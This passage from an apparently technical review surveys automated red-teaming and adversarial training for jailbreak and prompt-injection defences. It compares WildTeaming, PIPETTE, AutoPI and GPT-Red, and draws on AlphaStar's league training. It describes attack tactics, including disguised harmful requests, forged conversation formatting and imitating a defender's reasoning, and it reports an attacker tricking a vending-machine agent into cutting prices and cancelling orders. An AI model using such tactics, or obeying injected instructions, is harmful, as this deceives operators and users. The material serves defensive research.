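1. They took single-message conversations from two public chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept those that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged.
2. They sent each prompt to a model with light safety training and kept the prompts that got a harmful answer. This removed most plain requests and left about 16,850 prompts.
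3. They read about 200 of these by hand and defined 35 tactics.
4. GPT-4 went through the whole collection with those 35 as a starting list. For each prompt, it separated the underlying request from the tricks around it, quoted the words that carried each trick, and defined any trick that was new.
5. Software grouped the definitions by meaning. It ignored the names, because GPT-4 sometimes gave one trick several names.

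GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt, and the software sorted them into 5,688 clusters. Some were tactics that nobody had systematically documented, such as putting a disclaimer before the harmful material or disguising the request as a joke.

To make a new attack, the program picks a few tactics at random and prompts an ordinary language model to rewrite a plain harmful request using them. Two filters then discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful, and the program picks again. The resulting adversary uses human tactics, but in combinations and wording that may never have appeared in the logs.

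The researchers tested WildTeaming on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and compared it with PAIR, the automated method that refines an attack using the target's replies. When one success per request was enough, the two did almost equally well. On Vicuna, a small open model, WildTeaming succeeded on 93% of the requests and PAIR on 94%. On GPT-4 the figures were 80% and 79%.

The researchers also measured how often each method could find several different attacks on the same request. Let S(i) be the share of requests for which a method finds at least *i* distinct successful attacks in 30 tries. The score is the average for one to five attacks:

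score = (S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + S(4) + S(5)) / 5

On this measure, WildTeaming scored 88% and PAIR 60% on Vicuna. On GPT-4 they scored 60% and 45%, and on one other model the gap was under five points. AutoDAN scored between 19% and 20% on the open models, which is what a method gets if it nearly always finds one attack but never a second.

AutoDAN's diversity also looks very different depending on the measure. Its successful attacks on Vicuna were near-copies of each other, yet they contained 36 clusters of tactics, more than PAIR's 27. AutoDAN starts from jailbreak prompts written by people, which tend to combine many tricks in one message. A defender trained on its output would encounter all 36 tactics in much the same arrangement, and might learn to recognise only that arrangement.

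WildTeaming's lead over PAIR isn't clear evidence that human tactics are better. WildTeaming's rewriting program received a new selection of tactics for every attack, while PAIR kept revising its own attacks. A varied list from another source might have helped as much. A team could test this by giving the same rewriting program equal numbers of tactics from chat logs, a designer and machine-made attacks.

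### Training on the mined tactics

WildTeaming then used its adversary to build a training set of about 262,000 prompts with suitable answers. The set contains plain harmful requests, harmful requests disguised with two to seven tactics, and harmless prompts that resemble each kind. The paper compared a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on general instructions plus 200,000 of these examples with a model trained only on the general instructions.

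The attack success rate on 2,000 new disguised requests fell from 71% to 1.7%. Those requests came from the same program and the same pool of tactics, so the test mostly measured resistance to familiar tricks in new combinations. On a harder test, a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks that people wrote and shared as templates, the rate fell from 66% to 14%. Even this result may overstate how well the defender would resist new tactics, since some users in the chat logs had probably pasted in the same templates.

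A model trained on disguised attacks without the harmless look-alikes refused 55% of innocent prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on everything. Records of attacks contain no harmless look-alikes, so a team that trains only on records could teach its defender to treat an elaborate style as proof of bad intent.

### Why larger samples contain more tactics

The WildTeaming researchers also ran their tactic-finding procedure on attacks from other sources. These are four of the results:

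| Source | Who wrote the prompts | Prompts | Tactic clusters | Clusters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Ordinary users | 16,854 | 5,688 | 0.34 |
| "Do Anything Now" templates | People sharing jailbreaks | 666 | 510 | 0.77 |
| PAIR | A language model | 400 | 162 | 0.41 |
| HH-RLHF, public safety-training data | Human red-teamers | 500 | 66 | 0.13 |

*WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that the chat logs are the richest source. They have the most clusters, but they also have at least 25 times as many prompts as any other source in the table, and they rank third in clusters per prompt.

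Dividing by the number of prompts doesn't make the comparison fair either, because new tactics become rarer as a collection grows. Suppose attackers choose among 100 tactics, all equally likely, and use one per prompt. A sample of 100 prompts will contain about 63 of the tactics, or 0.63 per prompt. A sample of 1,000 will contain practically all 100, or 0.10 per prompt. The smaller sample's figure is about six times higher, even though the same attackers produced both samples.

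The same effect appears on a smaller scale when the two chat logs are combined. Separately, they have 2,526 and 3,903 clusters. If they shared no tactics, the combined collection would have 6,429 clusters, or 0.38 per prompt. It has 5,688, or 0.34 per prompt.

The solution is to compare samples of equal size. A researcher could draw 400 prompts at random from each source, count the clusters, repeat this many times and average the counts. The table doesn't contain enough information to do this, so it doesn't show whether logs cover more tactics than PAIR's attacks.

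The comparison gives some reason to doubt that human authorship guarantees variety. The 500 prompts from HH-RLHF contain far fewer clusters than the 400 from PAIR. The HH-RLHF red-teamers used fewer than two tactics per prompt, while the chat users used more than six. Part of that difference arises because the filter had already removed most of the plain requests from the chat logs.

### Estimating what a log has missed

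A count of recorded tactics doesn't show how many others people are using. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised a simple way to estimate part of this from the number of things that appear exactly once in a sample.

Suppose a log contains 5,000 attacks, each using one tactic, and 150 of those attacks use a tactic that appears nowhere else in the log. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack will use an unseen tactic is:

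150 / 5,000 = 3%

This is because an attack drawn at random from the log has a 3% chance of using a tactic that none of the other 4,999 used, which is the chance that it is one of the 150. The next real attack should have nearly the same chance of using a new tactic, provided that it comes from the same population as the others.

The estimate is a share of future attacks, so it doesn't measure how many tactics are missing. The missing 3% could be one tactic or hundreds of very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the researcher divides tactics. With only 27 broad categories, a large log may have no category that appears exactly once, and the estimate will then be zero. If the researcher splits the same attacks into thousands of clusters, many will have only one member and the estimate will rise.

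Even 3% can be a lot if attackers are persistent. Someone who makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 3% chance of using an unseen tactic, has a 95% chance of using at least one.

Attempts by one person are rarely independent, though, and contest logs contain many attempts by a few people. If one entrant sends the same trick 60 times and nobody else uses it, it is counted as a tactic seen 60 times, although only one person thought of it. Counting people instead of attempts gives a better estimate for a new attacker. If 30 of 100 entrants used a tactic that nobody else used, about 30% of new entrants should use one that isn't in the log.

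An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption behind both estimates. Once a defender learns to block the recorded tactics, attackers have a reason to abandon them, and the share of attacks using unseen tactics may rise from 3% to nearly 100%. We can't predict this rise from the log because the people in it faced a different defender. Good–Turing is therefore useful for deciding whether to collect more records of the same kind, but it gives no upper limit on how often a determined attacker will use unseen tactics. A high estimate still shows that the log is incomplete even for attackers who don't adapt.

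### When more attacks gave a weaker defender

He et al. tested directly whether a larger set of attacks produces a safer defender. They used two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and neither set of attacks included human records. Each attacker practised on 560 tasks in which an AI agent reads material containing a planted instruction. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

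The team trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set by reinforcement learning, then tested both on 40 tasks from another benchmark. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the untrained model. The two models faced three attack methods absent from their training. One was a fixed set of injections that imitate the formatting of a conversation. The other two were automated searches, which could make about 250 attempts at each task.

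The defender trained on 7,132 attacks let the attacker take control in 19 of the 40 tasks against whichever method worked best, compared with 11 for the defender trained on 4,282 attacks.

The team repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with supervised training, in which the defender copies the actions it would have taken without the injection. It also built a third attacker, PIPETTE, designed to find more tactics. The last two columns give the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the best attack method succeeded.

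| Defender | Attacker used for training | Attacks in training set | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 10 | 6 |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 4 | 2 |

PISmith's larger set of attacks produced a weaker defender than RL-Hammer's set in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those three the difference was only one or two tasks. This suggests that extra attacks don't reliably help. They weren't harmful in themselves either, since PIPETTE's sets were the largest and produced the safest defenders.

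Supervised training looks better than reinforcement learning in this table, but it made the defenders worse at their tasks. Without any attack, the original Llama model completed 40% of its tasks. After supervised training on the RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks, it completed about 16%.

He et al. suspected that RL-Hammer and PISmith had each found a few tactics and reused them across many tasks. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful attack diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software then reduced the descriptions to a small dictionary of recurring components. For each new attack, the software picked the components that came closest to reproducing its description, and a language model graded from 1 to 5 how fully they explained the attack. The researchers rescaled this grade to run from 0 (a new tactic) to 1 (a fully familiar one).

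The test was applied to the set of injections that imitate conversation formatting, which none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, the dictionary built from PIPETTE's attacks reached a score of about 0.60. The one built from RL-Hammer's attacks stopped improving at about 0.20, and the one built from PISmith's stayed flat or declined after the first two rounds.

PIPETTE uses the same score as part of its reward while it learns to attack:

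coverage reward = success × (1 − familiarity score)

Here success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, so strange text that fails earns no reward. The software rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals, so a tactic stops earning a reward once it is in the dictionary. It also keeps the old entries, because otherwise the attacker could return to an earlier tactic and collect the reward again.

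PIPETTE addresses an old problem in automated red-teaming. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, reported that reinforcement learning tends to make an attacker repeat nearly the same successful attack. Giving the attacker many different goals helped, but it still relied on a small set of tactics. They then had it make a series of attempts and rewarded it for differing from its earlier ones in style or tactics.

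He and colleagues are cautious about what their results establish. The three training sets differ in size and sampling as well as in variety, and nobody has checked the language model's familiarity grades against human judgements. Training sets of equal size would give better evidence on the cause. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of jailbreaks that held size constant and found that defenders resisted unfamiliar attacks better when the training set covered more skills. None of this work tests human records, but the same reasoning should apply to a contest log in which a few people sent thousands of variations on their favourite template.

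### A taxonomy written by hand

To avoid repetition, a designer can write a list of tactics and make the adversary try every one. Damianakis and Psounis's AutoPI does this for prompt injection. It uses PIAtlas, the taxonomy from *SoK*, which has six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each class covers one feature of the planted text that an attacker can change: how legible it is, who appears to have written it, how much it looks like an instruction, what reason it gives to comply, what situation it describes, and what form of answer it demands.

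For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a standard hand-written injection. A language model then writes one short attack for every sub-technique. If an attack fails, another call to the model diagnoses the failure, and AutoPI tries up to three variants of the same sub-technique. The search stops at the first success. AutoPI counts as a hand-designed adversary because people chose its tactics, although the language model writes the wording. It needs no training and no records of earlier attacks.

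The main test used 949 scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the defender. The competing methods included PIMiner, which uses a program to build a library of strategies in advance, and Climbing the Hill, which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning.

| Adversary | Techniques that worked at least once, of 34 | Average number in samples of 98 successes | Scenarios broken at equal computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
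| AutoPI | 31 | 22.9 | 43% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 57% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 | 84% |

Climbing the Hill broke nearly twice as many scenarios as AutoPI while using far fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. Using equal-sized samples matters here too, because it shrinks AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to two and a half.

A second version of AutoPI skipped the list and used its attempts to rewrite the standard injection. It broke 67% of the scenarios in 529 attempts each, compared with 43% for the full list, but the number of successful techniques fell from 31 to 20.

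Using one taxonomy both to generate attacks and to score them favours AutoPI. Damianakis and Psounis tried to limit this by having a language model label every attack without knowing which adversary wrote it. They also measured variety without the taxonomy, by how far apart the attacks were in meaning. On that measure PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI over the full set of scenarios, although AutoPI led on those that the standard injection had failed to break. The claim that AutoPI's attacks are the most varied therefore depends partly on accepting PIAtlas as the right way to classify them.

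Working through a list also doesn't guarantee that every tactic on it is tested fairly. Three techniques, including emotional appeal, never worked for AutoPI but did for a rival. Some may have come late in the order, after another attack had succeeded. Others may need a longer or more skilful attack than the one short line that AutoPI writes. Real injections usually combine techniques, but AutoPI used only one sub-technique at a time.

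The comparison includes no human attackers, but Damianakis and Psounis cite a PIAtlas finding that the usual agent benchmarks, whose attacks are mostly fixed templates, use only two to four of the six classes. Attackers facing a live defence relied much more on forged formatting, obfuscation and social engineering than the curated collections did. So a typical hand-written test set seems to cover fewer tactics than people use, while a systematic taxonomy can cover more than several trained attackers do. It is still unknown whether such a taxonomy also covers more than a large contest log. It is also unknown whether its attacks make better training data, because Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a defender on them.

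### Scripted attackers in simulated networks

Research on automated network defence has relied much more heavily on hand-designed adversaries. In a simulator such as CAGE 4 or CyberWheel, a defender watches a computer network and repairs machines that an intruder has taken over. The intruder is usually a script that chooses its next step by fixed rules. The script is part of the simulator, so a defender trained there practises against the script's tactics.

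Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, recorded more than 13,000 runs of scripted intruders against trained defenders. Runs of a single script unfolded in many different ways because random events and the defender's responses varied. But they all followed the same rules, so a simple count of recorded attacks would overstate the variety of tactics. A defender could practise on all the recorded runs without meeting an intruder that changes its plan after studying how the defender behaves.

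The team then built such an intruder. One language model summarises the logs of earlier runs, a second proposes a strategy, and a third turns the strategy into a program that attacks the network. The team trained only the second model, which has seven billion parameters, using the result of each attack as the reward. None of the models can look up hidden facts, such as which machines are decoys, so the intruder has to infer them from what happens.

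In CAGE 4, the trained attacker worsened four leading defenders' scores by an average of 628% relative to the standard script. Scores are penalties, so a change of that size would take a defender from losing 100 points to losing 728. In CyberWheel, the defender earned over 99% less reward against the trained attacker than against the script. The attacker had learned to avoid decoys and to change its priorities as the situation developed, which the scripts didn't do.

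These losses show that good results against a script are weak evidence that a defender can handle an intruder who adapts. They don't show that scripts make worse training partners than human records would. Masukawa and colleagues compared attackers rather than ways of training defenders, and an attacker trained against a particular defender will probably find weaknesses in almost any defender. To test the value of human records here, a team would have to train one defender against the script and another against an adversary built from logs of human intruders, then train a new attacker against each with the same amount of computing power.

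## Ordering and mixing adversaries during training

A defender can practise against a script, a clone of recorded humans and a trained attacker in one training run. Its designers must decide how often it meets each one, when to add new opponents, and how long to keep those it already beats. Practice time is limited, so games against easy opponents leave less time for hard ones, but a defender that stops meeting an opponent can forget how to beat it.

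### How often to meet each opponent

The simplest schedule gives every adversary an equal share of the games, which wastes many of them on opponents that the defender nearly always beats. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepMind's AlphaStar drew its opponents by difficulty instead. Let x(i) be the defender's current win rate against adversary *i*. The chance of meeting that adversary next is:

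P(i) = f(x(i)) / the sum of f(x(k)) over all adversaries k

Here *f* is a rule that turns a win rate into a weight. The team mainly used f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger *p* concentrates practice more heavily on the hardest opponents. Take p = 2 as an illustration, and a defender that wins 90% of its games against one adversary, 50% against another and 20% against a third. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each by 0.90 gives about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. Other rules divide the games differently:

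| Rule | Adversary the defender beats 90% of the time | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − x | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The last rule, x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the defender's own strength, which is useful when some adversaries are far too strong. Suppose a fourth adversary joins and the defender never beats it. Under (1 − x)², the defender plays 53% of its games against that adversary and can learn little from them, because it loses whatever it does. Under x(1 − x), it plays none. AlphaStar used x(1 − x) for learners that were struggling and (1 − x)^p for the rest.

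Sampling by difficulty makes the training scores look worse. In the example, the same defender wins 53% of its games with equal shares and 29% under (1 − x)². To find out whether the defender is improving, a team has to test it separately on a fixed set of opponents.

These rules also don't account for how common each kind of attacker is. Vinyals and colleagues wanted AlphaStar to beat everyone in the pool, and point out that a high average win rate can hide an easily exploited weakness. For a defender that will face a known mix of people, a compromise is to multiply each weight by that kind of attacker's share of the records. If the three adversaries represent 70%, 25% and 5% of recorded attackers, the (1 − x)² rule then gives 62% of the games to the middle one and 32% to the hardest.

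### Keeping old opponents

In plain self-play, the defender meets only the latest version of its opponent, so it can cycle through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors. To measure how much this matters, Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar with four different choices of opponent. They rated each resulting agent on its games against a fixed set of test programs, using a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 56% of games. They also recorded each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often.

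| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| The latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play achieved almost as high a rating as the mixture, but it produced a program that typically lost more than half its games against some earlier version of itself. Adding the old opponents fixed this without lowering the rating.

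Keeping old opponents in the pool helps only if the sampling rule picks them often enough. Once a defender beats an adversary 99% of the time, (1 − x)² gives that adversary a weight of 0.0001. In a pool with the 50% and 20% adversaries from the example, it would appear about once in 9,000 games. If the defender then forgot how to beat it, the problem would take a long time to show up in the training games. AlphaStar had separate machines that kept playing the programs against each other to update the win rates, and it reserved some games for old opponents that had started winning again.

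### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Each player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. A match lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

AlphaStar began with behavioural cloning on 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%. The team summarised the player's strategy in each replay by listing the first 20 buildings and units in order and recording which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The clone received this summary as an extra input, so the team could make it follow a particular recorded strategy. The team left the summary blank 10% of the time so that the clone could also play without one. After further training on 16,000 wins by very strong players, the clone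 was better than 84% of ranked players. That is slightly below the middle of the group it had copied, which is consistent with clones usually being weaker than the players they copy.

Reinforcement learning then started from the clone, with a penalty for departing from it. In some games, the program also received extra reward for following a strategy summary drawn at random from the human replays. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. Its first attempts at building aircraft would be clumsy and lose, so it would abandon them before discovering that aircraft can win. The extra reward kept the program trying such strategies.

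The programs trained in a league of twelve learners. Three were the main agents, one for each race, which correspond to defenders. The other nine were adversaries that the team called exploiters. From time to time, the league stored a frozen copy of a learner that the others could play against.

| Learner | Opponents | When the league stores a copy | Restart from the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents (3) | 35% current main agents, 50% past players weighted by difficulty, 15% old main agents that now beat them and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
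| Main exploiters (3) | Current main agents, with some practice against earlier ones if they rarely win | After winning over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiters (6) | Past players, weighted by difficulty | After winning over 70% of games against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

The exploiters did not need to be good all-round players. A main exploiter could win with one surprise attack that any prepared opponent would stop, and the main agents then had to learn to stop it. Restarting exploiters from the clone returned them to human-like play to look for a different weakness. New adversaries with human habits therefore kept entering the league, even after weeks of training.

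The full run lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players. AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's public server and reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked players with each race. Anonymity made the games realistic but stopped people from studying the program and planning against it, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the result doesn't directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. As a check within the league, the team built 17 programs that each followed a chosen strategy, such as an early attack with flying units. The main agents did better against these programs as training went on, although they never trained against them.

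### What AlphaStar gained from the records and the exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues removed the human data in stages to measure how much each use of it contributed. These runs covered one race on one map and had no exploiters.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Clone, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the clone as an anchor | 1,400 |
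| The same, with recorded strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was worse than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which was rated 418. Reinforcement learning that started from a clone of human players added only 84 points to the clone's rating, while also keeping the program close to the clone during training added another 380. So the program lost most of the benefit of starting from human play unless training kept pulling it back towards that play.

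The experiment probably exaggerates the need for human data. Each run stopped after 10 billion steps, about two and a half days at the full league's pace, so a program trained without human data had little time to catch up. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, eventually surpassed its human-trained predecessor. The test opponents also came from the human-trained league, so the ratings partly measure how well each program handled human-like play. The ratings are therefore more relevant to a defender that will face people than to whether strong play in general requires human data.

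The exploiters had a smaller effect. Main agents that trained on their own reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A lead of 284 points means winning about two thirds of games. The exploiters took a lot of compute, since they made up nine of the twelve learners in the full league and each used as much hardware as a main agent. The league also became harder to exploit, which a rating against a fixed set of opponents can't fully measure.

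### The same league on a smaller budget

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league with far less computing power in *TStarBot-X*. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and processed them at about 1/30 of its rate. It played only Zerg against Zerg and started from a policy trained to imitate 309,571 human replays.

Copying AlphaStar's method faithfully did not work well at this scale. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few types of unit. The main problem was that the exploiters restarted from the clone while the main agent never restarted. Training an exploiter for as many steps as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days after each restart. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, so they put little pressure on it.

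Han and colleagues responded by training six extra clones to get more variety out of the human records. Each clone learned from a subset of replays that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as an opening attack with worker units. Several exploiters then started from these specialised clones, so the league had varied adversaries from the beginning, rather than only after reinforcement learning had found them.

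They also let a restarting exploiter continue from an earlier exploiter that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, instead of always going back to a clone. If several were in that range, it took the one closest to 50%, because that one was competitive but still had room to improve. If none were, it started from its clone. This keeps the adversary's strength close to the defender's, for the same reason as the x(1 − x) rule.

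In week-long comparisons with the faithful copy, the new league's exploiters used more varied units and its main agents became clearly stronger. The league as a whole was only slightly stronger, so the exploiters' variety seems to have helped the main agents more than the exploiters' strength did.

The human anchor also worked less well than in AlphaStar. Han and colleagues' clone was weak. In some games against Platinum-level players, who are well below the best, it lost about half the time. They concluded that always holding the main agent close to this clone would keep it from improving efficiently. So they added a penalty, applied only in the first four minutes of each game, for moving too far from the main agent's own version from about 12 hours earlier. Progress sped up considerably after they introduced it. A clone that is a good starting point can therefore be a poor permanent anchor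 if the learner soon becomes much better than it.

A smaller change to the cloning stage also helped. People spend much of a StarCraft match doing nothing or giving routine orders, and an unadjusted clone mostly learned to do the same. When the team trained less on these actions and up to ten times more on rare ones, the clone's win rate against a strong built-in opponent rose from 68% to 85%. This adjustment is useful for a program that needs to win, but it would distort how often each tactic appears in an adversary meant to act like the recorded people.

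The final program won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. Everyone had to play Zerg, which was not the usual race of the two lower-ranked experts, so the score somewhat overstates the program's strength. The two top-level players, who had experience with Zerg, won one game out of twelve.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

Language models make it possible to skip human clones. Wallace and colleagues didn't build GPT-Red from records of human attacks, because they think these datasets are so small that defenders overfit to them. They cite earlier research for this, but don't report an experiment comparing a defender trained on human attacks with one trained on GPT-Red's. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, whose training data presumably included a good deal about how people attack language models, so it didn't have to learn the basics from scratch, as a StarCraft program does.

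Each round of training starts with a task, a defender and a goal, such as getting the defender to send a password to an outside address. GPT-Red writes an attack to a file and tries it on the defender. It can usually see what the defender did and how probable each word of the response was, and then revise the attack or write a program that generates variations. It has a limited number of tries, and only the final attack counts towards the scores. In a test with a prompted attacker that had no special training, revising one attack worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when the attacker had many tries.

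The order of attacks emerges from the competition between the two sides. In a smaller self-play experiment, the adversary's success rate fell each time the defender learned to block a kind of attack, then recovered when the adversary found another. Simple attempts to override instructions came early. The adversary later learned to imitate the defender's private reasoning, and the defender treated the imitation as its own. Later versions of the adversary did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the adversary does not seem to have cycled through the same strategies, as AlphaStar did in plain self-play.

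Adversaries trained against a single defender often found one narrow class of attacks and kept using it, much as Beutel and colleagues had seen in earlier attackers. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders helped, particularly when they resisted different kinds of attack, because no single attack worked on all of them. In one experiment, they trained an adversary against nine frozen defenders, then tested the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the adversary was adapting to each defender. PIPETTE rewards new tactics directly to encourage the same variety.

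The defenders also need to keep learning. Wallace and colleagues report, without giving figures, that adversaries trained against fixed defenders did well against those defenders but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat themselves.

They also compared three ways of training a defender: against a frozen model prompted to attack, against the same kind of model allowed to try out and revise its attacks, and against an adversary that learned through self-play. The defender trained by self-play became robust fastest and ended up the most robust against held-out attempts to override its instructions. This is good evidence that an adversary should keep learning during training. But no adversary, frozen or still learning, was trained to imitate human attackers, so the comparison can't show whether adding human records would make self-play work better or worse.

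### The comparison with human red-teamers

In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that the system found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios came from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

The people wrote their attacks during the contest in late 2025, while GPT-Red attacked an internal copy of the contest's scenarios in 2026. Neither the announcement nor the paper makes clear whether the 13% comes from the original contest results or from rerunning the old attacks on the copy. This could matter, because many of the Arena's successful attacks failed when repeated. But at least half of the repeats on GPT models worked, so rerunning the attacks probably wouldn't explain most of a gap this large.

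How much of the gap comes from the number of attempts is harder to tell. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and considerably better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red also had access to the defender. The contest entrants could try repeatedly too, but they saw only aliases for the models, and the published comparison doesn't match the two sides' number of attempts or time. So the 84% shows how effective GPT-Red is with its tools, but we don't know how large its lead is over a person with similar tools.

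GPT-Red did well in other unfamiliar settings. It practised on a simulation of the AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real one to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

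Even so, Wallace and colleagues don't claim that GPT-Red is always better than people, who may find classes of attack that it misses. It also had less training on attacks spread over several messages, attacks in images, and jailbreaks, which is a reason to keep collecting human attacks of these kinds in particular.

### When people use scripts

The line between human and automated attackers is less clear in practice than in these comparisons. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a public site with hacking challenges. The study's 30 challenges involved language models, for instance getting one to reveal protected information. People could type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them.

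For each challenge a person tried, the team recorded whether they eventually solved it. People who used some automation succeeded in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The rate was 76.9% for those who relied entirely on automation and 63.1% for those who combined it with manual work. Only about 5% of cases involved automation.

Here "automated" means a person running a script, so the results don't show that an AI attacker beats a human one. Skilled and persistent people may also be more likely to write scripts. The labelling adds to that problem. The team had no direct record of who used a script, so it relied on clues such as the number and timing of messages. Its initial rules labelled sessions with ten or fewer messages as manual and those with over 1,000 as automated, so someone who gave up after five messages counted as a manual failure. Combined approaches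 may have had a lower success rate because people turned to scripts after failing by hand on the hardest challenges.

Manual attackers still had an advantage on some challenges that required creative reasoning, where those who succeeded were often about five times faster. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people should devise the strategies and use programs to explore them thoroughly. GPT-Red does something close to this on its own, and a capable criminal would probably work this way too. A defender that trains only against clones of people typing by hand would get no practice against the long, repetitive searches that scripts make possible.

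Crucible, like the Arena, had a few extremely active users. One made 37,698 attempts, nearly 18% of the total, while the median user made 18. Sampling every attempt equally would give that one person too much influence on an adversary cloned from the data, but sampling users equally would understate how much of the traffic comes from a few persistent attackers. A team can train separate adversaries on persistent and typical users, then choose each one's share of the mixture.

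### Where human records belong in the schedule

None of this work identifies a best percentage of human data. AlphaStar and TStarBot-X used human records heavily, but during reinforcement learning their learners played only against programs that had started from human play, never against a replay or a live person. GPT-Red used no human clone, and the Arena's human attacks served only as a comparison. Human battles made up about one fifth of the final training data for Metamon, the Pokémon program, but its designers didn't present that as an ideal ratio.

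The case for starting from human records is strongest when random trial and error would almost never find a good tactic, as in StarCraft. It is weaker for language models, which can already write a plausible email before anyone trains them to attack. The same is true of the case for keeping agents close to a clone of human behaviour, but that also depends on how good the clone is. AlphaStar gained a lot from staying close to a good clone, while Han and colleagues thought their weaker clone would hold the main agent back. Keeping some adversaries close to a weaker clone could still be worthwhile if the aim is to keep them realistic.

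TStarBot-X gives the best reason to include recorded human behaviour in the mixture. Several clones with different styles can give the defender varied opponents when there isn't enough computing power for self-play to produce that variety. A reasonable design for a language model would combine a GPT-Red-style adversary with a few clones of different groups of attackers. The clones need a guaranteed minimum share of the games, perhaps 10%, because sampling by difficulty would otherwise drop them once the defender learned to beat them. The 10% figure is a starting point for experiments, since no study here has varied the share while keeping everything else fixed.

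Every team needs some recorded human attacks for its test set, even if it trains on none. A team with only a few hundred should probably keep most of them for testing, because a self-play adversary can generate more training attacks but can't show how the defender performs against people.

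## How the defender overfits to known human tactics

A defender that beats its training adversaries may have learned something that works only in training. It may have memorised particular attacks, or learned to exploit mistakes that a cloned adversary makes and people don't. Or it may have found the best reply to real human habits, which leaves it vulnerable to anyone with different habits. The training score rises in all three cases, so a team needs a separate test for each.

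| Fault | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised attacks | An email assistant refuses a recorded attack but obeys a rewording of it | Rewording the recorded attacks makes them work again |
| Exploited clone errors | A poker program bluffs constantly because the clone folds where people would call | The defender scores much better against the clone than against the people it copies |
| Best response to human habits | A defender always throws paper because people favour rock | The defender does well against the recorded people and badly against an opponent trained to beat it |

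### Memorised attacks

Memorisation is the easiest fault to detect, because the team only needs to reword attacks it already has. A second sign of overfitting is that the defender rejects harmless text that looks like an attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection tended to reject text because it came late in the prompt, contained words common in the attack examples, or covered a topic missing from the training data.

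An attack success rate can't show whether a defender relies on shortcuts. If every attack in a log contains the word "urgent", a defender that rejects every message containing that word will have a perfect score on that log. The test set therefore also needs harmless messages that resemble attacks, such as those in WildTeaming's training data.

### Errors that only the clone makes

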